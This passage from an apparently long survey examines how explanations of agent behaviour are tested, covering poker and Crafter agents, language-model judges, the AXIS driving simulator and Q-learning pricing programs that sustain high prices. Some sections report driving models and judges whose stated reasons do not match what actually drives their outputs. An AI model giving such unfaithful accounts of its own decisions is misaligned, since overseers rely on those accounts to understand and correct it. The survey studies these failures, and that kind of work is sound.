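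The 46 percent is not the share of true statements in the answers. Each answer is tested on its own predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. A tested answer may also mention what happened after a particular edit, and the evaluator could reuse that edit. In a companion experiment on tables of medical, criminal and credit records, the researchers gave such copied edits only 30 percent of the normal credit, but they describe no discount for Crafter. They also did not include a comparison where the untested version could run the agent just as often without aiming at specific claims. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

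The companion experiment also shows why the researchers wanted agents with unusual goals. On the familiar records, a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the tested explanations and about 0.5 for guessing. General knowledge about diabetes or reoffending was enough to predict the classifier's output. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important input, the unaided model fell to 0.60 in the results table (the text gives 0.68), while the tested explanations scored 0.71. GPT-4's default account of the rescue robots similarly made explanations look faithful whenever the robots happened to behave that way.

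Tests on the agent are local, so swapping the cards shows only what the program does in one altered hand. Kim and colleagues also point out that when a change alters the decision, what was changed may not be the decision's only cause. Like DAgger, the method requires someone to run the agent on states they choose. All three agents played alone. In a team, the tester would have to change what a partner does as well as what the agent sees.

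Wang and colleagues tried something close to this with models that kept numerical estimates of each opponent's traits, such as aggressiveness. They changed one number and left the rest of the prompt alone. If a model's stated reason for an action is that an opponent bets too aggressively, lowering the aggressiveness estimate should affect the model's play. After changes to that estimate, the models chose a different action from the recorded one in 25.3 percent of cases on average, compared with 24.6 percent when the researchers reran the same decisions with nothing changed.

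The paper's own figures give little support to its argument that the beliefs still matter because the shifts went in the expected direction. Qwen3-32B, for example, raised about four percentage points more often than before both when the researchers made an opponent look more aggressive and when they made it look less aggressive. When agents act partly at random, a test needs unedited reruns for comparison, or ordinary variation will look like the effect of the edit.

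### Errors by language-model judges

People matched the key points in the grid-world study, and even they did not always agree. The 2026 version reports that experts gave identical marks in 70 percent of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72. Correcting for chance can't raise agreement, so the two figures must come from different ways of counting partial matches, or one of them is wrong.

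In the Crafter study, a language model wrote the predictions, but the agent's behaviour determined whether they were right. The judge could still affect the score by misreading a claim or proposing an edit that made no sense. When a smaller model replaced the evaluator, the score for tested answers fell from 46 to 28 percent, still ahead of the next best method at 17 percent. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people would make better predictions from these answers.

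The poker audit relies most heavily on the judges because its score consists of their opinions. Individual judges' scores correlated only weakly with a rule-based rating of the decisions, at 0.29 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking. On the river, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.27. The judges agreed more with one another, but they may make the same mistakes.

They were much better at stating whether a player over- or underestimated an opponent, and were correct 95 to nearly 100 percent of the time. This was easier than it sounds because the prompt contained both the player's estimates and the measured values, so the judge only had to compare their rankings. Wang and colleagues recommend trusting such categories and rankings more than absolute scores.

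In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured judges' errors directly. They took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, caught 83 to 95 percent of the broken steps when asked about that step alone. They also rejected 10 to 30 percent of correct steps. Given a whole solution, they located the broken step exactly in only 56 to 68 percent of cases, and reported an error in 40 to 55 percent of the correct solutions.

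When most claims are true, false alarms can make up a large share of a judge's warnings. Suppose a summary contains 82 true claims and 18 false ones, and the judge has o4-mini's error rates on single steps. The judge would flag about 17 of the false claims and 9 of the true ones, so a third of its warnings would be wrong. At DeepSeek-V3.1's rates, more than half would be wrong. Newer models may do better, and checking claims about an agent is a different task from checking mathematics. A study that uses a judge should therefore measure these rates on its own material.

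Judges were also too generous about completeness. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70 percent of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for coverage. Judges may be just as lenient when asked whether a summary leaves out anything important, which is a good reason to measure recall against a list of points written beforehand.

Irrelevant labels can influence judges too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare pairs of document summaries. They kept the summaries the same and changed only the label for the kind of system that had written each one, or added a meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the reasons given for them shifted. The effect shrank markedly when judges first had to write down evidence for each criterion and then score the summaries from those notes alone, which they could not edit. The poker judges,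 by contrast, gave their scores before the supporting quotations.

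## Driving explanations tested in a simulator

A car often changes lanes because of something another car did. Testing that explanation requires changing what the other car did and checking whether the first car still changes lanes. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that runs such tests in a driving simulator. A language model proposes the changes, reads the results and writes the explanation.

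AXIS follows an earlier method, CEMA, which Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. CEMA rewinds the scene to a point before the action, simulates 100 varied continuations, and ranks possible causes by how reliably they accompany the action.

### One lane change, from question to answer

A road with two parallel lanes leads to a T-junction. Vehicle 0 is in the right lane when vehicle 1 cuts in from the left lane and slows down sharply to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. Vehicle 2 is waiting at the junction. Four seconds into the run, a user asks, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"

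The language model first receives a written record of the scene, including the vehicles' manoeuvres. It then has up to ten rounds, and in each it chooses one of four queries:

- "what" returns what a vehicle is doing at a given moment.
- "remove" takes a vehicle out from the start.
- "whatif" forces a vehicle to carry out a given manoeuvre from a given moment.
- "add" puts in a new vehicle with a starting point and a goal.

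The simulator lets the vehicles respond to the change and returns their new movements, together with vehicle 0's rewards, such as a score for how soon it reaches its goal. The model writes a provisional explanation after each round and can stop early. On average, it used about five rounds. In the published example, the exchange runs as follows:

| Query | Result | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
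| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | It was changing to the right lane. | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane. |
| Remove vehicle 1. | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane. | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1. |
| What if vehicle 0 had kept its lane? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane. | Keeping the lane would have been less safe and less efficient. |
| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | It was giving way. | Vehicle 2 had no influence. |

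The final text attributes the move to vehicle 1, whose "earlier lane change blocked its path, slowing it down". In an example from the version that Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, GPT-4.1 without the simulator got the cause backwards, writing that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

Some of the four conclusions have stronger support than others. Removing vehicle 1 shows that its presence mattered, but not that its lane change did. To test the lane change, the model would have to keep vehicle 1 in the left lane. DeepSeek-R1's final text for the same question reports both tests. The model never removed vehicle 2, so the claim about that vehicle is based only on the observation that it gave way.

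### When removing a car misleads

The idea of cause behind "remove" is that vehicle 1 caused the lane change if the lane change disappears without it. Let Y(S) be 1 if vehicle 0 still changes lanes after the tester removes the set of vehicles S, and 0 if it does not. Vehicle i then counts as a cause if

$$Y(\varnothing)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Y(\{i\})=0$$

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this the but-for test and describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits.

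One weakness of removing a car is that it tests the effect of the car's presence, not of its behaviour. In another AXIS scenario, vehicle 0 turns right onto a main road without stopping because vehicle 1, which has priority, has halted to let a third car pass. If the tester removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 will presumably still turn without stopping, since it has one car fewer to wait for, and the tester would wrongly conclude that vehicle 1 had no influence. The right query is "whatif", with vehicle 1 driving on instead of halting.

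The but-for test also fails when either of two cars alone would have caused the same action. Suppose vehicles 1 and 3 are both driving slowly in the right lane, and either would be enough to make vehicle 0 move over. Vehicle 2 is at the junction and has no influence on vehicle 0.

| Vehicles removed | Does vehicle 0 change lanes? |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| 1 | yes |
| 2 | yes |
| 3 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | yes |
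| 2 and 3 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | no |

Vehicle 0 still changes lanes when any one of the other three vehicles is removed, so an explanation based on single removals would wrongly say that the lane change had nothing to do with other traffic. Removing vehicles 1 and 3 together prevents the lane change. An explanation method can avoid this mistake by searching for the smallest set of vehicles whose joint removal prevents the lane change. AXIS cannot do this because its "remove" query takes only one vehicle.

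Testing joint removals would take little computation in these scenes. The largest has five vehicles, so there are 15 ways to remove one or more of the other four. Ten rounds are too few to try them all, but a program could do so without asking the language model. With 19 other vehicles, there would be 171 pairs and more than half a million combinations, so a tester would have to start with pairs of nearby cars. *CausalAgents* (2022) used joint removal for a different purpose, to test models that predict traffic. It deleted either all the road users classed as relevant to a self-driving car or all those classed as irrelevant, and compared the predictions.

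Joint removal can also lead a tester to blame a car that did nothing. Suppose vehicle 1 cuts in, and vehicle 3 would have taken the same gap if vehicle 1 had not. If the tester removes only vehicle 1, vehicle 0 still changes lanes because vehicle 3 cuts in instead. Removing both prevents the lane change, but vehicle 3 never left its lane in the actual run. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) handles it with a definition of causation by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which holds some facts at their actual values during the test. The tester would keep vehicle 3 in its lane and remove only vehicle 1. Vehicle 0 then stays in its lane, which identifies vehicle 1 as the cause. AXIS would need to combine a "remove" and a "whatif" in one query to run this test.

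Identifying the causes does not determine how much each agent contributed. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou and Singla, 2022) argues that an agent's responsibility should depend partly on how many of the actual causes it takes part in.

CEMA is less vulnerable to the two-car problem because its simulated continuations vary several cars at once. If vehicles 1 and 3 are each slow in half of the continuations, independently of each other, then vehicle 0 changes lanes every time vehicle 1 is slow and half the time when it is not. Vehicle 1's slowness is therefore associated with the lane change, and by symmetry so is vehicle 3's. However, an association may also reflect how other cars reacted to the lane change.

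### Scores with and without the simulator

The evaluation used ten scenarios and 22 questions. Five language models each answered every question twice, once from the initial record alone and once with the simulator. Another model, Claude 3.5, judged the answers in three ways:

- For preference, it rated how detailed, satisfying and complete each explanation was, and how well it showed when to trust the car.
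- For correctness, it compared the explanation with an expert's account of the scene.
- For prediction, it read the record and the explanation, then picked vehicle 0's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each.

It also made the predictions without any explanation. In each cell below, the first figure is for the unaided explanation and the second is for AXIS.

| Explanation by | Correctness (1–5) | Preference (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
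|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | – | – | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, while preference fell for three, though only slightly for o4-mini.

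The paper's headline figure, a 23 percent improvement in goal prediction for four models, compares AXIS with the unaided explanations. Averaged over the five models, those unaided explanations left the judge slightly worse at predicting goals than no explanation did, and no better at predicting actions. Compared with no explanation, AXIS improved the judge's predictions by an average of 9 or 10 points for goals and about 4 for actions.

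The difference is clearest for Llama. With its unaided explanations, the judge predicted actions correctly 27 percent of the time, about the rate of random guessing among four options, compared with about 53 percent when it had no explanation. The simulator raised the figure to 64 percent, but about 26 points of that rise only undid the harm, and 11 were an improvement on no explanation. For DeepSeek-R1, explanations left the judge's goal prediction 6 points below the baseline with or without the simulator.

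With 22 questions, each answer is worth about 4.5 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rise from 59 to 73 percent is three more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Llama's gain of eight correct answers is harder to attribute to chance. The questions are also not independent, because several concern the same scene. None of the unaided explanations led to a correct prediction in the ninth scenario, while all of them did in the tenth.

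Some of the gain may also come from information about what happens after the question. The simulator runs each scene to its end, so an AXIS explanation can mention what vehicle 0 does next, while the unaided model is given only the record up to the question. A fairer comparison would give the unaided model an unaltered run of the scene to the end.

AXIS did best on the five scenarios with ordinary driving. In two others, a car behaves erratically. The models mostly ignored this and never proposed a query that forced a car to drive irrationally. In the last three, a vehicle is hidden from view. Although the prompts warned that this was possible, the models either missed the hidden vehicle or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden.

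Gyevnár and colleagues argue that "remove" and "whatif" are the most informative queries, and point out that DeepSeek-V3, which failed to use them, had the lowest correctness score with AXIS. But DeepSeek-V3 also had the lowest score without the simulator, and its gain of about 0.55 was the second largest of the five, so its low score with AXIS is weak evidence about which queries help.

### The best round, chosen by the judge

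For each question, the table reports AXIS's preference and correctness scores from the round where their combined score was best, rather than from the last round. The unaided models had only one attempt each. When scores are noisy, the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the simulator adds nothing. An ordinary user also could not select the best round this way, because doing so requires the expert's account.

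An appendix to the 2025 version by Gyevnár and colleagues gives the average over all rounds for each scenario. Weighting the scenarios by their number of questions gives these changes in correctness relative to the unaided explanations:

| Model | Change with best round | Change averaged over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.23 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.55 | +0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.45 | +0.03 |
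| o4-mini | +0.64 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.27 | −0.07 |

Without the selection, when scores are averaged over all rounds, correctness improves for three models and hardly changes for the other two. These averages include early drafts, so they may understate the quality of the finished explanations. Prediction accuracy also changes without the selection, even though it wasn't a criterion. With Llama's explanations, action predictions were correct about 55 percent of the time across all rounds, barely above the 53 percent without any explanation.

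The researchers also used three of the ten scenarios to decide which parts of the record to give each model, keeping the parts that raised correctness. Those scenarios then counted towards the final scores.

### A judge in place of readers

No human read the AXIS explanations as part of the evaluation. The judge's preference scores seem a poor substitute for human ratings, because the judge often gave low marks to explanations that left out raw data such as exact times and distances. Gyevnár and colleagues note that people might find such data superfluous. The prompts had also told every model not to include raw lists of positions and actions, and had told Llama to be as short as possible. Llama's preference score fell the most.

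They know about the missing data from the judge's stated reasons, which may also be unfaithful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, notes that the studies it reviewed had not checked whether judges' explanations of their scores were faithful.

Length had the opposite effect on prediction. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest correctness scores, but their longer explanations, which named more causes, seemed to make the judge worse at picking a goal and a manoeuvre.

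The correctness scores are easier to defend, because the judge had an expert's account to compare with. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of software failures, found that language models' judgments of whether an explanation got the cause right largely matched those of 12 people. Their judgments of brevity matched less well, with the models passing about 90 percent of explanations and people passing 58 percent. However, the correctness scores also depend on the expert's account being right. In the first AXIS scenario, vehicle 0 moves to the right lane, but the expert account given to the judge describes a move to the left.

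Other studies disagree about how well such judges can substitute for people. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictions from tables of data, and its ratings correlated fairly well (0.69) with those of 48 people. But its faithfulness ratings did not match the results of a direct test. The researchers removed the inputs that an explanation called important, one after another, and measured how much the prediction changed. The correlation between this measure and the judge's faithfulness ratings was −0.13.

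As in the poker audit, judges can agree with one another without being right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people rated legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another more than the people did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average.

In the main study of CEMA, 200 people rated its explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people, and those who had read explanations reported more trust in self-driving cars. But Gyevnar and colleagues (2023) did not ask the participants to predict what the car would do, and a false explanation can also increase trust.

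### Planned cars and learned drivers

The vehicles in both studies follow planning algorithms, which search through possible manoeuvres for a good one, and did not learn their behaviour by training. The simulator's answers are unusually reliable because the same kind of algorithm drives the cars in the original and altered runs. For a real car among human drivers, a claim such as "vehicle 0 would have stayed in its lane" is only as trustworthy as the simulator's model of everyone on the road. However, CEMA's rankings held up when the researchers made its traffic predictions much less accurate.

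AXIS should also work with trained policies, since it only needs to override some actions and let the other agents respond, but the AXIS paper does not report testing it on any. Tests on learned driving models suggest that the models' own explanations are unreliable and that an outside check is needed. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) applied the two interventions from the fallen-tree example to such models, which each control a single vehicle. They erased the object named as the reason in tests of three models, and rewrote the reasoning in tests of four. Changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the planned path much less than blanking out the cameras did. They conclude that the stated reasons are only weakly coupled to the driving.

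*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found the same with cruder edits, which inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The models planned nearly identical paths each time, as long as they could see the road or had a record of their own recent motion. In further tests by Foutter and colleagues, the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that did not match their actions. Training a model to keep its reasons consistent with its actions made its path predictions about 5 percent less accurate.

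## Do pricing algorithms punish price cuts?

Much of the worry about pricing software comes from the claim that learning algorithms keep prices high by punishing any competitor that undercuts them. This claim is a simplified explanation of a learned two-agent strategy, and a competition authority has good reason to check whether it is true. Economists generally use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by the prospect of retaliation. High prices alone may mean only that the algorithms have not learned that a price cut would be profitable.

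The sentence makes a behavioural claim, that a price cut brings retaliation, and a mechanistic claim, that this retaliation keeps prices high. Trained programs rarely cut their prices, so both claims concern off-path behaviour, and a researcher has to force a cut to test them.

### How the programs learn

The evidence behind the sentence comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their simulated market, two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, each program simultaneously chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. In a single-period game, the competitive price would be about 1.47. At that price, neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. Joint profit is highest at about 1.93, the monopoly price.

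Both programs use Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total future profit from charging price a in situation s. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

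Here π is the profit just earned and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate α is 0.15. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so a unit of profit in the next period is worth 0.95 now. Suppose an entry is 5.60, the program earns a profit of 0.34 at that price, and the best entry in the new situation is 6.00. The entry then rises to 5.67. All other entries stay the same, including those for prices the program did not try.

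The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest entry as the share of random choices shrinks towards zero. Training ends once neither program's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

In the main experiment of 1,000 runs, the programs ended up with an average of 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. They were not told to collude and could communicate only through prices.

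### One forced cut

After training, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then followed their learned tables again. The other program lowered its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. When the usual price was 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The cut reduced the cutter's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

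After a small forced price cut, both programs then charged even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this further drop, while a system simply drifting back to its earlier price would be unlikely to. When they varied the learning settings, harsher price responses went with higher final profits (a correlation of 0.76).

### A price war that deters and one that does not

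A chart of prices falling and recovering does not show whether the price cut was profitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period while prices are high, a seller that undercuts the other earns 14 for one period, and the discount factor is 0.9. Prices stay low for two periods after the cut, and both sellers earn 10 again from the fourth period on.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Discounted total |
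|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 10 | 10 | 10 | 27.10 |
| Cut, then a harsh price war | 14 | 4 | 4 | 20.84 |
| Cut, then a mild price war | 14 | 9 | 9 | 29.39 |

The second row, for example, is 14 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4. Both price wars look like punishment, but only the harsh one deters the price cut. The cut is unprofitable if the seller earns less than about 7.66 in each of the war's two periods.

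The calculation also depends on how patient the programs are. With a discount factor of 0.35, the harsh price war no longer deters a price cut, because cutting is worth 15.9 over the three periods and not cutting is worth 14.7. If retaliation keeps prices high, impatient programs should charge less. They did in the 2020 experiments, where the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35.

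### Price wars after a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars follow price rises as well as price cuts. The summary "They punish whoever undercuts" omits this, because it implies that only price cuts are punished. Epivent and Lambin also report that the programs may settle on outcomes worse than competition and penalise departures from them.

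Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on a large scale. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, switched learning off, and examined each pair's frozen tables. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs. When one was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still lowered its own in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and the price then recovered in the same way.

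Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic collusion* that this is still genuine collusion. A grim trigger strategy, the textbook example of a collusive rule, charges the high price until anyone departs from it in either direction, then competes forever. This is a fair defence of the word "collusion", although they admit they are puzzled that trial and error would teach programs to punish higher prices.

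The defence fails because a reader who relied on the sentence would predict the wrong response to a price rise in about 94 percent of the pairs. "They respond to any departure from their usual prices" is shorter and more accurate.

### The same chart from strategies that do not deter

With 15 prices, there are far too many strategies to check individually. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduced the choice to two prices, the competitive one ("low") and the monopoly one ("high"). Each program then has 16 possible strategies, few enough to examine all 256 pairs. Two sellers at the high price earn 0.338 each, and two at the low price earn 0.223 each. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

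They give an example of a pair that passes the forced-cut test although its strategies are not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one program could gain by changing its own strategy:

| Last prices (A, B) | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | high |
| low, high | low | low |
| high, low | high | high |
| low, low | high | high |

If a tester forces A to charge the low price, both algorithms charge it in the next period and then return to the high one. A earns 0.368 and then 0.223 instead of 0.338 in each period, so it loses from the cut unless it discounts future earnings heavily (a discount factor below about 0.27). On a chart, this looks like punishment for the price cut.

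If the tester instead forces B to charge the low price, A keeps charging the high one. B could therefore keep undercutting A and earn 0.368 in every period. To find this, a tester has to force each program in turn, and for more than one period. The 2022 paper also calls for tests of permanent price cuts and permanent price rises.

In 1,000 simulations with two prices, 41 percent of pairs of programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", in which both charge the high price if their last two prices matched and the low price if they differed. Another 2.4 percent learned grim trigger. Both strategies are equilibria that punish price cuts. In 3.6 percent of pairs, both programs always charged the low price, and the remaining 53 percent did not reach an equilibrium. Both programs charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices occurred without an equilibrium that punishes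 price cuts. Longer exploration raised the share of punishing equilibria to about 55 percent.

den Boer and colleagues also objected that the 2020 charts showed averages, which might conceal runs with quite different price patterns. The pair-by-pair count in the later audit largely settles this point in favour of the original description. In 98 percent of the pairs, both programs returned to their earlier prices, or to the same repeating cycle of prices, after a forced cut.

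### Punishment by the program that made the cut

Retaliation requires one seller to respond to another. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) made that impossible by letting each program see only its own last price. The market had five possible prices and stronger competition than in the 2020 study. Over 100 simulations, average prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive level.

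When Courthoud forced one program to cut its price, the other kept charging the high price because it could not see the cut. The first program then lowered its price further before raising it again. It earned more in the period of the cut and less in the periods after, so a chart of its profits looks like punishment even though the rival did not react.

Courthoud's explanation concerns the end of training, when random choices are rare and two in a row are very unlikely. After a program tries a price cut at random, it almost always takes its next price from its own table. If that price is a bad one, the loss that follows lowers the program's estimate of the cut's value, and the program never learns that cutting twice would have been better.

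Something similar may happen in the original setting, where the program that made the cut also helps keep prices down. After a small forced cut, that program lowers its price further as soon as it regains control, although the other program's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that it expects to be punished, but Courthoud's programs can do the same when the rival does not punish cuts.

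The practical test is to keep the rival's behaviour fixed and let the program learn again. Courthoud did this in both settings, and each time the retrained program found a strategy that earned more than its original one. Against a rival that always charged the competitive price, the retrained program found no better strategy.

### High prices because nobody learned to cut

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that high prices can last without any punishment. All the entries in the pricing programs' tables start at zero, and the programs explore for a limited time, choosing prices with higher entries more often. Suppose both happen to charge the high price throughout this period. The entry for that price grows, while the entry for undercutting stays at zero because neither program has tried it. When exploration stops, both programs charge the price with the highest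 entry, which is the high one, so the entry for undercutting never changes.

The proof shows that this outcome has a positive probability but does not estimate how often it happens. With two firms and 15 prices, the guaranteed minimum probability is at most about one in 50,000. The same argument shows that the competitive price can also lock in. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the learned tables contain either a grim trigger or a rule that drops to the competitive price after a departure and then climbs back in steps.

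In the 2020 experiments, the programs visited each entry about 20 times on average through random choices alone, so they had tried undercutting. Chica and colleagues accept that after long exploration, a low estimate for undercutting may reflect learned punishment rather than too little experience with it.

Calvano and colleagues (2023) call high prices "spurious" collusion when the programs are only missing a chance to earn more, and "genuine" when retaliation sustains the prices. They compare two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a cost of 1 and customers who will pay up to 2. In the first, optimistic initialisation, the programs' profit estimates all start far too high. Each price a program tries earns less than estimated, so the program keeps switching prices until the estimates match actual profits. In the second, the programs explore by choosing prices at random,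 as in the 2020 study.

With optimistic initialisation, prices ended up high even when the programs had no memory or hardly valued the future, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain those prices. With random exploration, programs without memory settled at or close to the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. Programs with memory charged more the more they valued the future, until they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits. Programs retaliated against forced price cuts under random exploration, but not under optimistic initialisation when they lacked memory or hardly valued the future.

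This is the strongest evidence that the prospect of lower future profits influences the Q-learning programs, and any rival account must explain it. It is not conclusive, because the discount factor also affects how fast the programs learn, as noted in the 2020 paper.

### Looking for the best plan against a frozen partner

The 2026 audit confirmed that the one-period cut is usually unprofitable, as it was in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92 percent). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then looked for the most profitable plan of any length against the partner's frozen table. A computer can work out this plan exactly because the partner's reaction to every pair of prices is known.

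On average, the best plan earned 17.5 percent more than the program's learned behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs had no better plan, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

Both results can hold at once, as the example with a discount factor of 0.9 shows. In the harsh price war, the cutter earned 4 in each of the two bad periods because it went back to its old habits. Suppose a better choice of price would have earned it 8 in each, with the other seller reacting in the same way. Cutting would then be worth 14 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 8 = 27.68, more than the 27.10 from leaving prices alone. The same retaliation therefore deters a seller that cuts once and carries on as usual, but not one that plans ahead.

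The result seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which reports that about half of its runs reached an equilibrium and that programs gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation changed one price at a time and assumed that the program would then return to its learned table. The 2020 paper says it solved "linear equations", which supports this reading, because the equation for a fully optimal plan contains a maximum and so is not linear. If they are right, in many of the reported equilibria a program could have earned more by following a longer plan.

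Differences in training may explain part of the gap. The audit's main population trained for a fixed two million steps, with restarts every 10,000 steps. Five more pairs, trained until their strategies were stable as in the 2020 study, left an average gain of 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, but Courthoud's retrained programs also support this explanation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude from their audit that collusion survives "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". This is right about the longer plans but too strong as an account of learning. Nearly all the cuts that programs try late in training are single random ones, the kind that the price war makes unprofitable. Retaliation may therefore help stop the programs from unlearning their high prices, even though it would not stop a seller that planned ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say they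 do not rule out a stabilising role against simple cuts. One direct test would be to suppress the other program's reaction to every experimental cut during late training and see whether prices fall.

### Returning to high prices from anywhere

The audit gives another reason to distrust the price chart. With learning and random choices turned off, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair. There are only 225 price pairs, so play must settle into constant prices or a repeating cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of trained algorithms, play settled into the same prices or cycle from every starting point. Their prices would therefore return to that pattern after any disturbance, whatever its cause.

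Calvano and colleagues had found the same property, that every starting point leads to a single destination, in 92 percent of their runs. They took it to mean that the programs resume cooperation after any departure. The property can occur with or without punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, is a punishing equilibrium in the two-price market, and it returns to the high price from every starting point within two periods. A single destination therefore means that recovery is not evidence of punishment, but it does not show that punishment is absent.

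Even without training, pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices after 70 percent of forced cuts, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs. The untrained pairs took about 14 periods to return, instead of 5.

In another test, each trained program played against a grim-trigger opponent, starting at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut that price and set off permanent competition. The audit takes this as a sign that they have no working model of their opponent. A less damaging possible explanation, for at least some programs, is that the starting price differed from their usual one and they responded to the unfamiliar situation with a price war, as they would with their own partners.

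Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote punishment rules by hand in tables of the same size, and these rules worked as intended. The programs could therefore have represented a clear punishment rule, but the tables they learned show no such orderly pattern.

### A new partner

A program that has learned to punish price cuts should still do so against an opponent it did not train with. Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The researchers describe coordination as "almost completely pair-specific".

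The audit turned learning off and re-paired the programs in 2,000 random combinations. It measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The average price fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. It was almost as low (0.138) when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

This shows that the high prices depend on the pairing, not on either program alone. It is weaker evidence about punishment, because the audit averaged over all 225 starting points. Two grim-trigger programs would also average near zero, even with their original partners, since they charge the high price only if both did so in the previous period.

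A program can also pass the test without being able to punish anyone. According to the audit, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion carried over to new settings when each program's only input was its own last price. Such programs cannot react to anything a new partner does, including a price cut. Testers should therefore measure average prices and also repeat the forced cut with the new partner. In the rematched pairs, a forced cut hardly stood out from ordinary price movements.

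For a regulator, separating programs that trained together would lower prices only until the new pairs had learned to coordinate, unless learning stayed off.

### Programs with neural networks

All of these results concern algorithms that use simple tables. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which neural networks set prices on a continuous scale. Each observation also updates the estimates for nearby prices, so these programs learn in about 50,000 periods.

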